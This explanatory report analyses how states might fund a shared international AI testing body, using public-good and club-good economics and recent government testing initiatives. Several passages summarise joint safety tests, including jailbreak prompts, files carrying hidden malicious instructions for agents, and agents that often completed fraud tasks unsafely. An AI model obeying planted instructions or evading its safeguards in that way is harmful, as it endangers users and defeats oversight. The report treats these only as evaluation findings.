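# Collective-action and club-good models of a shared international AI testing body

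## What is a shared AI testing body, and why is it hard to fund?

A shared AI testing body would be a single organisation that several states fund to test the most advanced AI systems on their behalf. Governments already test such systems separately through national institutes, some of which compare methods through an international network. A shared body would replace part of that effort with one budget and one team. The idea most interests middle powers, meaning states with money, expertise or markets that matter for AI, but without the resources of the United States or China.

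A shared testing body is hard to fund because a state can benefit from tests that other states paid for, so each has a reason to let the others pay. In some international organisations, one very large member eases the problem by paying far more than anyone else. A testing body of middle powers could not count on this, because the two largest AI powers might both stay outside. Economic theory can help answer whether a small group of states could sustain the body without them, but the question is also partly factual, and there is little evidence. The main agreements that governments published between 2024 and late 2026 provide for meetings, guidance and declarations, and none announces a jointly funded testing organisation.

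### What the testers do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so its developer cannot list in advance everything that users will do with it. Developers keep releasing stronger models, and a government can learn little about this year's model from a test of last year's. Testing is therefore an ongoing expense, like running a weather service, rather than a one-time expense like building a bridge.

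An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what harm it could cause and how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises guidance on how to run such a test. The evaluators first define what they want to find out and choose relevant benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also set the conditions under which the model produces its answers and the criteria for marking them, so that their results can be compared with another team's. They then try to get the best performance the model can give, which is called capability elicitation. This step takes skill, and mistakes are dangerous because a model that fails at hacking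 only because the testers set it up badly will look safer than it is. The evaluators also keep logs and check their own equipment for faults.

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, whatever its official name. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute, the United States' is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and France's is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the governments at a summit in Seoul described the institutes' work as research, testing and writing guidance.

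The mix differs from country to country. The British institute tests frontier models for their capabilities and their potential for misuse, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, though it depends on developers for access, and Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model in 2026. The American centre has a brief that leans towards industry. The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, told it in June 2025 to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help companies write voluntary standards, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) records. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent agency.)

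### How a shared body would differ from the existing network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders agreed to link the institutes, and the UK government announced that they would share information about models and their risks, monitor particular incidents and pool resources for research. CAISI dates the founding of the resulting forum to November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

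After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. In the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, British officials attributed the change to the group's evolving priorities. The new name dropped "safety", and the stated task became the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Members do not all want the same thing from the Network. According to NIST, the American centre takes part to further technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

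The Network mostly produces documents. In February 2026 it published points of consensus and open questions on automated evaluations, and in July 2026, when members met in Seoul again, it completed its first best-practice guidance, addressed to third-party evaluators. Individual institutes also wrote shorter papers. Singapore's covered testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. The French institute's covered what evaluators should do first when time, computing power, access and expertise are all short, and recommended that they work out which decision a test will inform before they run it.

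The Network may have no money of its own. The official announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 mention no common budget or staff, though a press release could easily omit a small fund for meetings. None of the Network's published output needs a common budget, because national institutes can write guidance, host each other at conferences and publish papers while every employee stays on a national payroll.

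A shared testing body would need three things that the published accounts of the Network do not describe.

The first is a common budget. Each government now decides alone how much to spend on testing, and if it cuts its institute's funding, the other institutes carry on as before. Members of a shared body would have to commit money to a common account, probably for several years at a time, because nobody can hire specialists or reserve computing power with only one year of funding promised. If one member left, the others would have to make up the difference or accept fewer tests.

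The second is a common staff. One team could test a model once for all the members, whereas separate institutes might each run much the same test. This is the main economic attraction, especially for a small state that could not afford a full institute of its own. But the staff would answer to the members jointly, so no government could redirect them on its own to its most urgent worry.

The third is a common mandate, an agreed text on what the body tests, who decides, and who sees the results. Who sees the results is awkward to settle. In a paper that AISI describes, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they work but practise "selective disclosure", withholding such things as hazardous chemical or biological data and methods for defeating a model's safeguards. Ten separate institutes can each decide what to withhold, but a shared body would need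 a single rule, which would determine much of what a paying state gets for its money.

There is no sharp boundary between a shared testing body and a network of institutes. A network that hired a permanent secretariat would have a small common budget, and a group of institutes could divide the tests among themselves and contribute work instead of money. Both would still face the problem of who contributes, on a smaller scale.

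### Why each state would rather not pay

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people who have not paid.

A public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks past, and the council cannot turn it off only for people who haven't paid their taxes.

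A club good is something that members share, that can exclude non-payers, and that can become crowded. A members' swimming pool is an example. A gate keeps out people who haven't paid, and members can swim without getting in each other's way until the pool gets crowded.

AI testing could resemble a public good or a club good. A report that anyone can download is like a public good, and a confidential briefing for members is more like a club good. But if the briefing leads a developer to repair its model, people in countries that never paid will also use the repaired version.

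Free-riding means enjoying a good that others pay for without paying a share. For example, a dozen households on a private lane might collect money to fill the potholes. If one household gives nothing, its car still runs as smoothly as the others on the repaired road. That household may have declined without being stingy, because it correctly saw that the repairs would go ahead anyway.

Suppose the same lane also has a large hotel, whose guests use the road all day. The owner would rather resurface the whole road at his own expense than lose bookings. If he also owns the land under it, he may be able to make the households contribute. Among states, the hotel owner's counterpart is a dominant state, which gains enough from a good to pay for it alone or is strong enough to make others pay. Academics usually call such a state a hegemon.

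A shared AI testing body is hard to fund because of a collective-action problem. Every state in a group may be better off if the body exists and all of them pay for it than if nobody does. Yet each government weighs the full cost of its own contribution against only its own share of the benefit. It may also expect the others to pay regardless, in which case its money changes little, or expect them not to, in which case its money may be wasted. Either way, it is tempted to hold back. When enough governments reason like this, the body is too small or does not exist at all, even though they all wanted it. Better information about the dangers of AI would not necessarily help, because the problem comes from the gap between what a contribution is worth to the group and what it is worth to the contributor.

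This is only a tendency. States do pay jointly for a number of things, and the good may still be provided if the group is small enough or if one or two members benefit enough. Excluding those who don't pay, as a swimming pool can, may also help. But the argument gives a reason to treat declarations of support with caution. Signing is easy for a government, and the theory is about whether it will pay when the time comes.

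### What governments have promised so far

In three initiatives on international testing from autumn 2026, governments outside the two largest AI powers asked for more evaluation. None of the initiatives settles who would pay for it.

The earliest is the September appeal by the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb. The official text on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at that stage.

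The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

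This comes closer to a shared testing body than anything else governments signed that autumn, but it still falls some way short. An institution that enables verification might run its own tests, or might only check that somebody else had run them. The text contains no pledge of money. Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that it is not binding and sets up neither an agency nor a testing regime. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, called it "just a call to action", but said it might be a promising sign that middle powers are learning to coordinate. According to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, a Romanian news report, leaders from 31 countries joined a follow-up meeting online, after which experts from interested states were to discuss possible international mechanisms.

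The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 goes further into the practice of evaluation. President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments, AI companies and researchers at the Élysée Palace, and the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), singles out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promise to offer whistleblowers secure channels, and developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to build in ways to shut a model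 down. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation, but they keep wide discretion because the commitment applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The Dutch government lists nine governments that signed the declaration, all on 9 November: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Early press reports, including Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, listed only the first six. Nine is the better figure because the Dutch list is official and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), drawing on a communiqué from the French presidency, places the other three countries at the meeting. The reporters may have worked from an early list,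 since the declaration stayed open to new signatories. The Dutch page also lists nine companies, while the press lists ten, adding Sakana AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The declaration provides no money and founds no organisation. The signatories recognise that existing networks, including the Network, can help make evaluation results more comparable, and they agree to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would be useful. The public repository is the item most relevant to funding, because somebody will have to build it, check its contents and keep it up to date, and the declaration does not assign the work or the cost to anyone. The repository will be open to every government, including those that contribute nothing.

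The membership lists do not show an obvious founding group either. Of the Network's ten members, Australia, the European Union (through the Commission), Kenya and Singapore appear only on the September list, and France, Japan and the United Kingdom only on the Paris list. Only Canada is on both, and South Korea and the United States are on neither. Four states outside the Network also signed both texts: Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Chatham House noted that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI. Canada is therefore a plausible early member of a shared body, though nothing in these texts shows that it or any other signatory would pay for one.

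The most recent initiative comes from Britain, which presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that the G20 would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). On 30 November he gave a parliamentary committee more detail on the proposal, now called the Manchester Compact after the city where G20 leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four safeguards: humans should stay in control of AI systems, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public should share in the benefits.

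So far the compact is an intention, with no agreed text or signatories, and neither that article nor the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, mentions funding. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the summit before acting. The British institute is to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and he has offered its expertise to AI companies for independent evaluations of their models. Britain would presumably pay for that work, while other countries could use the standards for free. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so a compact there would need their agreement, whereas a shared body of middle powers would have to survive without them.

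## What kind of good does AI testing produce?

A shared testing body would produce several things, some of which would be far easier to keep from outsiders than others. A government deciding whether to pay would want to know which ones it could get for free.

### What the body would produce

Testing methods and software are the clearest public good. One institute can use a program without reducing what is available to others, and once developers publish the code, they cannot take it back. Inspect, from Britain's institute, and Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that Singapore's institute uses, already work this way. States can download both even if they have never helped fund them.

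Test questions are an exception because sharing them with more members can make them less useful, even though no member uses them up. This effect is known as crowding in club-good models. A model trained on the questions may score higher on them than it would on new ones. Keeping the questions or the answers private reduces this risk, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But each additional government that holds a secret question bank is another place from which it could leak.

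Published findings are a public good for the same reason that published software is. Confidential findings, such as the exact steps by which testers got round a model's safeguards, are a club good, and they also lose value if too many people have them. The Network's members have not settled which findings to publish and which to keep confidential, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

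An early warning can start as a club good and become a public good. Suppose the testers discover that a new model can break a program that most banks use. If only members are told, they could protect their own banks while outsiders could not. Once the program's maker releases a repair, everyone is safe, including countries that never paid. The body can therefore exclude non-payers only until the repair is released, and even before then, staying silent would be awkward if a neighbour's hospitals ran the same program.

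Evaluators' time and computing power are private goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) classes computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent as resources that owners can withhold and that one user can use only at the expense of others. A testing team that spends March on a model that worries Canada cannot spend that month on one that worries Kenya. Members could share the team as a club while it had spare capacity, but they would soon have to agree on whose requests to put first.

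The last output is a recognised verdict, a judgement on a model that several governments agree to rely on, for instance when deciding whether public hospitals may use it. Any number of governments can rely on the same verdict, and it becomes more useful to the developer as more of them do, because there are fewer separate tests to pass. If the body publishes its verdicts, outsiders can copy them, but it could still refuse them a say in the standard and the right to ask for a test.

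| Output | Does one state's use leave less for others? | Can the body exclude non-payers? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and software | No | Not after publication | Public |
| Private test questions | Slightly, because each holder adds a risk of leaks | Yes | Club |
| Published findings | No | No | Public |
| Confidential findings | Slightly, because each reader adds a risk of leaks | Yes | Club |
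| Early warnings | No | Yes, for a short time | Club, then public |
| Evaluators' time and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private, or club while there is spare capacity |
| Recognised verdict | No | Only from requesting tests and setting the standard | Mostly public |

These entries apply the definitions to a body that does not exist, and some could change depending on its rules. For example, if it published everything within a day, a place in the testing queue would be almost the only benefit it could offer paying members.

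### The case for calling AI safety a global public good

Some scientists and officials go further and describe AI safety as a whole as a global public good. Blomquist and Siegel work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and their co-authors include researchers from Concordia AI, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment. They start from the fact that an unsafe system can harm people in other countries, and making it safer can protect them. Companies therefore have the same reason to underspend on precautions as governments have to underspend on testing, which is an argument for public funding and coordination between states.

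Blomquist and colleagues compared several international statements from 2024, which differed on what the good is. The scientists who signed the Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety meant safety protocols and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, which Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson and other experts put forward, concerned shared scientific understanding of AI. A United Nations advisory body also included institutions and infrastructure.

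Their most useful distinction for a testing body is between the good itself and the tools for supplying it. Safe AI may benefit everyone, but whoever controls the tests, staff and computers can still withhold them. A testing body's members would therefore pay what its confidential briefings are worth to them, which could be far less than the resulting repairs to models are worth to everyone.

The paper also describes disadvantages of the label. If safety is treated as everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may find it easier to avoid theirs. Companies may do less safety research if everyone expects them to give the results away. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their development, as many feared limits on carbon emissions would.

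*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (De Neufville and Baum, 2021) separates situations in which acting for the group also serves the individual from those in which it does not. Only the second kind produces free-riding in the usual sense. The review describes three kinds of solution: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by a community. No government stands above states to make them pay for a testing body, and a market cannot sell the public part of its output because that part cannot be withheld. That leaves self-organisation, which depends heavily on how one state's contribution combines with another's.

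### How contributions combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good often combine in ways other than the addition that the usual theory assumes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for combining them. In each, xᵢ is the effort of member i, n is the number of members, and X is the amount of the good that everyone enjoys.

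Under the sum rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. If three states put in efforts of 2, 3 and 7, each benefits from the full 12. Cutting carbon emissions works like this, since a tonne cut has the same effect on the climate wherever it is cut.

Under the weakest-link rule, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so the same three efforts yield only 2. For example, if each household on an island builds the stretch of flood wall in front of its own house, the wall protects the island only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

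Under the best-shot rule, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so the efforts yield 7, the largest of them. When several laboratories look for a vaccine, the best vaccine serves everybody and the others add little.

To see why the rule matters, suppose each unit of X is worth 4 to state A and 6 to state B, and that an effort of x costs a state x²/2, so each unit of effort costs more than the last. Each state considers only its own benefit and stops when another unit of effort would cost it more than it gains.

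| Rule | What the states do by themselves | What would be best for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A gives 4 and B gives 6, so X = 10 | Each gives 10, so X = 20 |
| Weakest link | Each gives 4, so X = 4 | Each gives 5, so X = 5 |
| Best shot | Either A gives 4 or B gives 6, and the other gives nothing | One state gives 10, so X = 10 |

Under the sum rule, the two states reach half of the level that would be best for them jointly. Under the weakest-link rule they reach four fifths, because neither can rely on the other to make up for it if it does less. B would like to go up to 6 but gains nothing by going above A's level of 4. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to the original paper, also finds that the less willing party sets the outcome and that the best joint result is somewhat higher. Moving from 4 to 5 would leave A 0.5 worse off and B 1.5 better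 off, so B could pay A to do more and both would gain.

Under the best-shot rule, A and B each have a reason to wait for the other to do the work. If B acts alone, B ends up with 18 and A with 24. If A acts alone, A ends up with 8 and B with 24. The shortfall in this small example is about as bad as under the sum rule, but Hirshleifer found that, in general, the best-shot rule makes underprovision worse than the sum rule does, while the weakest-link rule considerably reduces it.

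Laboratory evidence supports him. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had participants contribute in turn under each rule. The results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free-riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. Unlike governments, the participants did not have to defend a budget in parliament, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size among governments.

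Many real goods fall between the pure rules. For those between the sum and the weakest link, Hirshleifer ranked the efforts from smallest to largest and gave each a weight: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The sum rule gives every effort a weight of 1, while the weakest-link rule gives the smallest a weight of 1 and the rest 0. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, efforts of 2, 3 and 7 yield 5.25, so the smallest effort has the most weight but the others still count. Economists call such cases weaker-link goods, and their counterparts near the other extreme better-shot goods. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot rules as the limits of these wider families.

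A fourth possibility is a threshold, below which effort achieves nothing. If T is the minimum, X equals the sum of the efforts when that sum is at least T, and zero otherwise. A testing body probably has such a minimum, because one with half the staff and a quarter of the computing power it needs cannot produce a trustworthy test. Suppose T is 10 and the efforts are again 2, 3 and 7. If the state giving 3 leaves, the total falls to 9 and the good disappears. This makes that state a pivotal member and gives it a strong reason to stay. The state giving 2 has no such reason, since the other two reach 10 without it.

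A funding threshold can also stop a body from ever starting. If every government expects the others to contribute too little to reach it, they will all keep their money and the threshold won't be met.

### What the joint testing exercises involved

The Network has run three joint testing exercises, and they provide the best available evidence of how contributions to AI testing combine in practice.

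*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran in October and November 2024. They tested an openly available model, Llama-3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and performance in fourteen languages. The institutes knew that models already scored close to the maximum on some of these, but they wanted to find out whether three teams giving the same test would get the same result.

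The teams' results on the mathematics problems did not match at first. The British team measured 94.8 per cent and the American team 96.4, while the Singaporean team measured 89.9. The teams exchanged code and records and traced the gap to two small choices: how the software read the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's figure was 96.2.

A second evaluation team is useful even when it is no better than the first, because it can catch errors. If Singapore's team had worked alone, it might have published the lower figure, and no reader could have seen the mistake. This complicates the idea that one excellent evaluation can serve everybody. Evaluating a model is therefore more like a better-shot good than a pure best-shot one.

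The reading test fits the best-shot rule more closely. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With plainer instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The highest score is a better guide to what the model can do at its best than the average of the three. However, a team can tune its instructions so closely to one test that the score overstates the model's ability.

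Contributions added up most clearly in the next exercise, which tested models across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutes and government offices from nine of the Network's ten members tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore's institute ran the tests, and the participants translated over 6,000 prompts and had people mark the answers in languages they knew.

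The models' safeguards worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, though usually within 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. On average across the languages, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of the other's. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. The testers were surprised that privacy safeguards worked less well in English than in other languages. The teams ran most tests only once and had few human markers, so Vij and colleagues treat these results as indicative.

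The work also depended heavily on local knowledge, which is more important for a shared body. A third AI model also marked the answers, and its marks differed from the human markers' in 18.9 per cent of Japanese cases and 15.0 per cent of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

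*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, extends the point to more serious dangers. It says the same answer may be low-risk in one place and dangerous in another, depending on local infrastructure, institutions and attackers. A public finding is therefore available to everyone but more useful to some than to others, which slightly limits free-riding. Kenya can read a British report for free, but if it wants to know how a model behaves in Kiswahili, someone who speaks Kiswahili has to test the model.

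The third exercise dealt with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The fraud and leaks strand gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction.

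The larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23 per cent. The highest rate in any language was about 57 per cent. These rates were well below those in the language exercise, but the models and tasks were different, and many failures came from agents that could not use the tools.

The participants' contributions were mostly additive. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, France supplied tasks from an existing benchmark and tried a different set of instructions for the automated markers, and South Korea checked whether a model's size and settings changed the results. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The work also had a weakest-link element, because translators had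 to change the tools as well as the tasks. If they changed a name in only one, the tool could fail however careful everyone else had been.

The United States took part in the pilot but in neither later exercise, and China does not belong to the Network. Nine members completed two rounds of joint testing without either country. That is mildly encouraging for a shared testing body, but the members were contributing staff time to small projects on methods, which did not require them to keep a permanent team or get access to an unreleased frontier model. The projects also did not produce a recognised verdict. The language exercise did not disclose which model had which score, and the agent exercise did not name its models.

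### When one country does not act

Testing protects people only if somebody acts on the results. Suppose a shared body finds that a model gives real help to people trying to make a biological weapon. If nineteen countries order their cloud companies to stop hosting it but a twentieth does not, users everywhere may still be able to reach it through that country. If the developer has released the model for download, anyone with suitable computers can host it. Blomquist and colleagues compare the problem to disease control, where a gap in one country's surveillance can endanger all the others.

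Hirshleifer's relatively optimistic result for weakest links helps little here, because it holds when every member of the group wants the good, as A and B both did. If a third state places no value on stopping the model, its effort is zero, and so is the minimum. That state may also be outside the group, where the members have no budget or vote to influence it with.

In practice the good is probably a weaker-link one. Countries that know about the danger can block some foreign services, repair their own systems and warn their laboratories, and these steps have some value even if one country does nothing. But each country that fails to act makes a finding less valuable to the states that paid for it. A testing body could do excellent work and still lose support because its members cannot use its findings.

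### When testing helps a rival

Some states may not be better off with more testing, although the argument so far has assumed that all of them are. To elicit a model's best performance, testers have to find techniques that a rival can also use to make the model more useful. A detailed report on how well a model attacks computer networks can also show a rival government which model to buy.

Developers also benefit from the testing. Vij and colleagues included a chapter of lessons for them and described the detailed annotations as a resource for improving models' capability and safety. The companies behind the tested models thus received a quality check from nine public bodies. A government may reasonably ask why its taxpayers should pay to improve a foreign company's product, particularly if a domestic company is trying to compete with it.

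The effect on contributions can be large. In the worked example, each unit of the good was worth 6 to state B. Suppose B also believes that each unit helps a rival, and counts this as a loss of 5. The net value to B falls to 1, so under the sum rule B contributes an effort of 1 instead of 6. If B counts the loss as 7, it would prefer no testing.

How far this applies depends on the kind of test. Blomquist and colleagues think that some safety work is clearly separable from work on capabilities, including protocols for testing safety properties and tools that detect harmful content. They think evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning are not clearly separable, because progress on those may make AI more capable. Checking whether a model refuses fraudulent requests in Telugu gives a rival very little, but working out how to get the best hacking performance from an unreleased model could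 give it a great deal. A body concerned with frontier models would have to do work closer to the second example.

Confidentiality reduces the problem but turns a public good into a club good. The choice of members also reduces the problem. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries with advanced AI but no part in the main rivalries could act as "safety entrepreneurs", though they add that the states with the most advanced AI are currently competitors too. Many middle powers have no leading developer to protect and would lose little if a test helped an American or Chinese company. France has more reason to hesitate because it is home to Mistral.

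## Why do states underpay, and who pays most?

A middle power that would lose nothing from better AI testing still has to decide how much to pay for it. The standard economic account of that decision is the theory of voluntary contributions, in which a group cannot tax its members, so each member chooses its own payment and takes the others' payments as given. The theory predicts that free-riding will leave the good underfunded and that the member that values it most will pay for most of what the group gets.

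The theory usually assumes the sum rule and a pure public good, so it applies better to a testing body's published work than to its confidential briefings.

### What the group needs and what each state chooses

Suppose another £1 million of testing would be worth £400,000 to one state, £300,000 to a second and £100,000 to each of five more. The seven states would gain £1.2 million in total, so they should fund it. But no state would fund it alone, because even the state that benefits most would lose £600,000.

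The economist Paul Samuelson gave the general rule in the 1950s. A group has the best level of a public good when the marginal benefits of all its members add up to the marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Marginal benefit is what one more unit is worth to a member, and marginal cost is what that unit costs to produce. Members' benefits add up because they all use the same unit, but a state deciding alone stops where its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost (MBᵢ = MC). Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, derived the same contrast for countries that share a defence and concluded that allies who choose separately will always stop too early, as long as they would still value more of the good.

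A larger example shows how big the gap can be. In it, ten states each value testing at v ln G, where v measures how much the state cares about testing, ln is the natural logarithm, and G is the group's total spending in millions. The logarithm makes each extra million worth less than the one before. The ten values of v are 40, 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5, which add up to 145.

With this formula, one more million is worth v/G million to a state. The first state keeps paying until G reaches 40, where 40/G equals 1. At that point, another million is worth only 0.75 million to the second state and 0.125 million to each of the last four, so none of them pays anything. The best level for the group as a whole is G = 145, where 145/G equals 1.

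| | Each state chooses alone | The ten share the best level in proportion to v |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 40 | 145 |
| Payment by the first state | 40 | 40 |
| Payment by the second state | 0 | 30 |
| Payment by each of the last four | 0 | 5 |
| Value to the group of one more million | 3.6 million | 1 million |

All ten states prefer the right-hand column. The first pays the same 40 as before and gets more than three times as much testing, and the others gain more from the extra testing than they pay for it. But the arrangement would not last if payment were voluntary. If the second state kept its 30, total spending would fall to 115. The state would lose about 7 in benefits from the reduced testing, for a net gain of about 23. One of the smallest states would save 5 by not paying and lose less than 0.2.

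The example exaggerates in two ways. Under this formula, a world without any testing is infinitely bad, so some state always pays, but real governments sometimes leave useful projects unfunded. The formula also treats the first state as equally willing to spend its fortieth million and its first. In practice, a government that has already spent a lot becomes less willing to spend more, while one that has spent nothing has money to spare.

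### Why the size of the group matters

Mancur Olson, an American economist, turned this reasoning into a theory of group size in 1965. Let V be what the good is worth to the whole group, C its total cost, and F the fraction of V that goes to one member. That member gains by paying the full cost alone if F is greater than C/V. If a testing body costs 50 and is worth 200 to the group, a member that receives more than a quarter of the benefit would rather pay for everything than go without. Ten equal members would receive 20 each, so none of them would pay the full 50.

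The ten states above are what Olson called a privileged group, because at least one of them gains enough from the good to pay its full cost alone. Such a group will probably get the good even without an organisation, though bargaining over who should pay can still fail.

In an intermediate group, no member would pay for everything, but the members are few enough to notice when one of them stops paying. The others' bills then go up, and they may stop paying too. A member that foresees this may keep contributing. Olson thought nobody could predict from theory what such a group will do, except that it will need some agreement or organisation to get anything done.

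A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. However much its members want the good, they have no reason to contribute unless somebody compels them or offers them something else in return.

Larger groups do worse at providing a shared good because each member's share of the benefit is smaller, a few members are less likely to gain enough to pay for everyone, and agreements are harder to negotiate. How much each member wants the good also matters. A group with one very keen member is more likely to get some of the good than a group of the same size in which everyone is equally lukewarm.

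If a shared testing body with about ten members cost more than any one state would pay, its members would probably be an intermediate group. The body's funding would then depend on whether a smaller set of members, which economists call a k-group, gained enough from it to cover the cost between them.

### How one state's payment displaces another's

*On the private provision of public goods*, by Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), is the standard account of who contributes and what happens when money moves between contributors. In its model, money spent on the shared good can't be spent on anything else. An example with two states shows how this constraint spreads the burden.

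One state has 100 to spend and the other has 80. Each likes to divide what it has equally between its own needs and the shared good. Alone, the richer state would spend 50 on the good and the poorer one 40. When they share it, the richer pays 40 and the poorer 20. The richer state has its own 100 and benefits from the other's 20, so it wants half of 120, or 60, spent on the shared good. The poorer state has 80 and benefits from the other's 40, so it also wants 60 spent. Neither will add more once the total reaches 60, although 90 would be best for the two together.

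Both states pay this time, but the richer gives a larger share of its income, 40 per cent against 25 per cent, which leaves each with 60. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature, prove that contributors with the same preferences always end up equally well off, as these two do. A state contributes nothing if its income is below a certain level, which here is 60.

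Surprisingly, a small transfer between contributing states doesn't change the amount of the good they fund. If the richer state gives the poorer one 10, each has 90 and pays 30, and the total is still 60. The economist Peter Warr found this in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian later generalised it. A large transfer can change the total if it makes a contributor stop paying. If the richer state gives away 50, it stops paying, and the other state, which now has 130, pays 65, so the total rises slightly.

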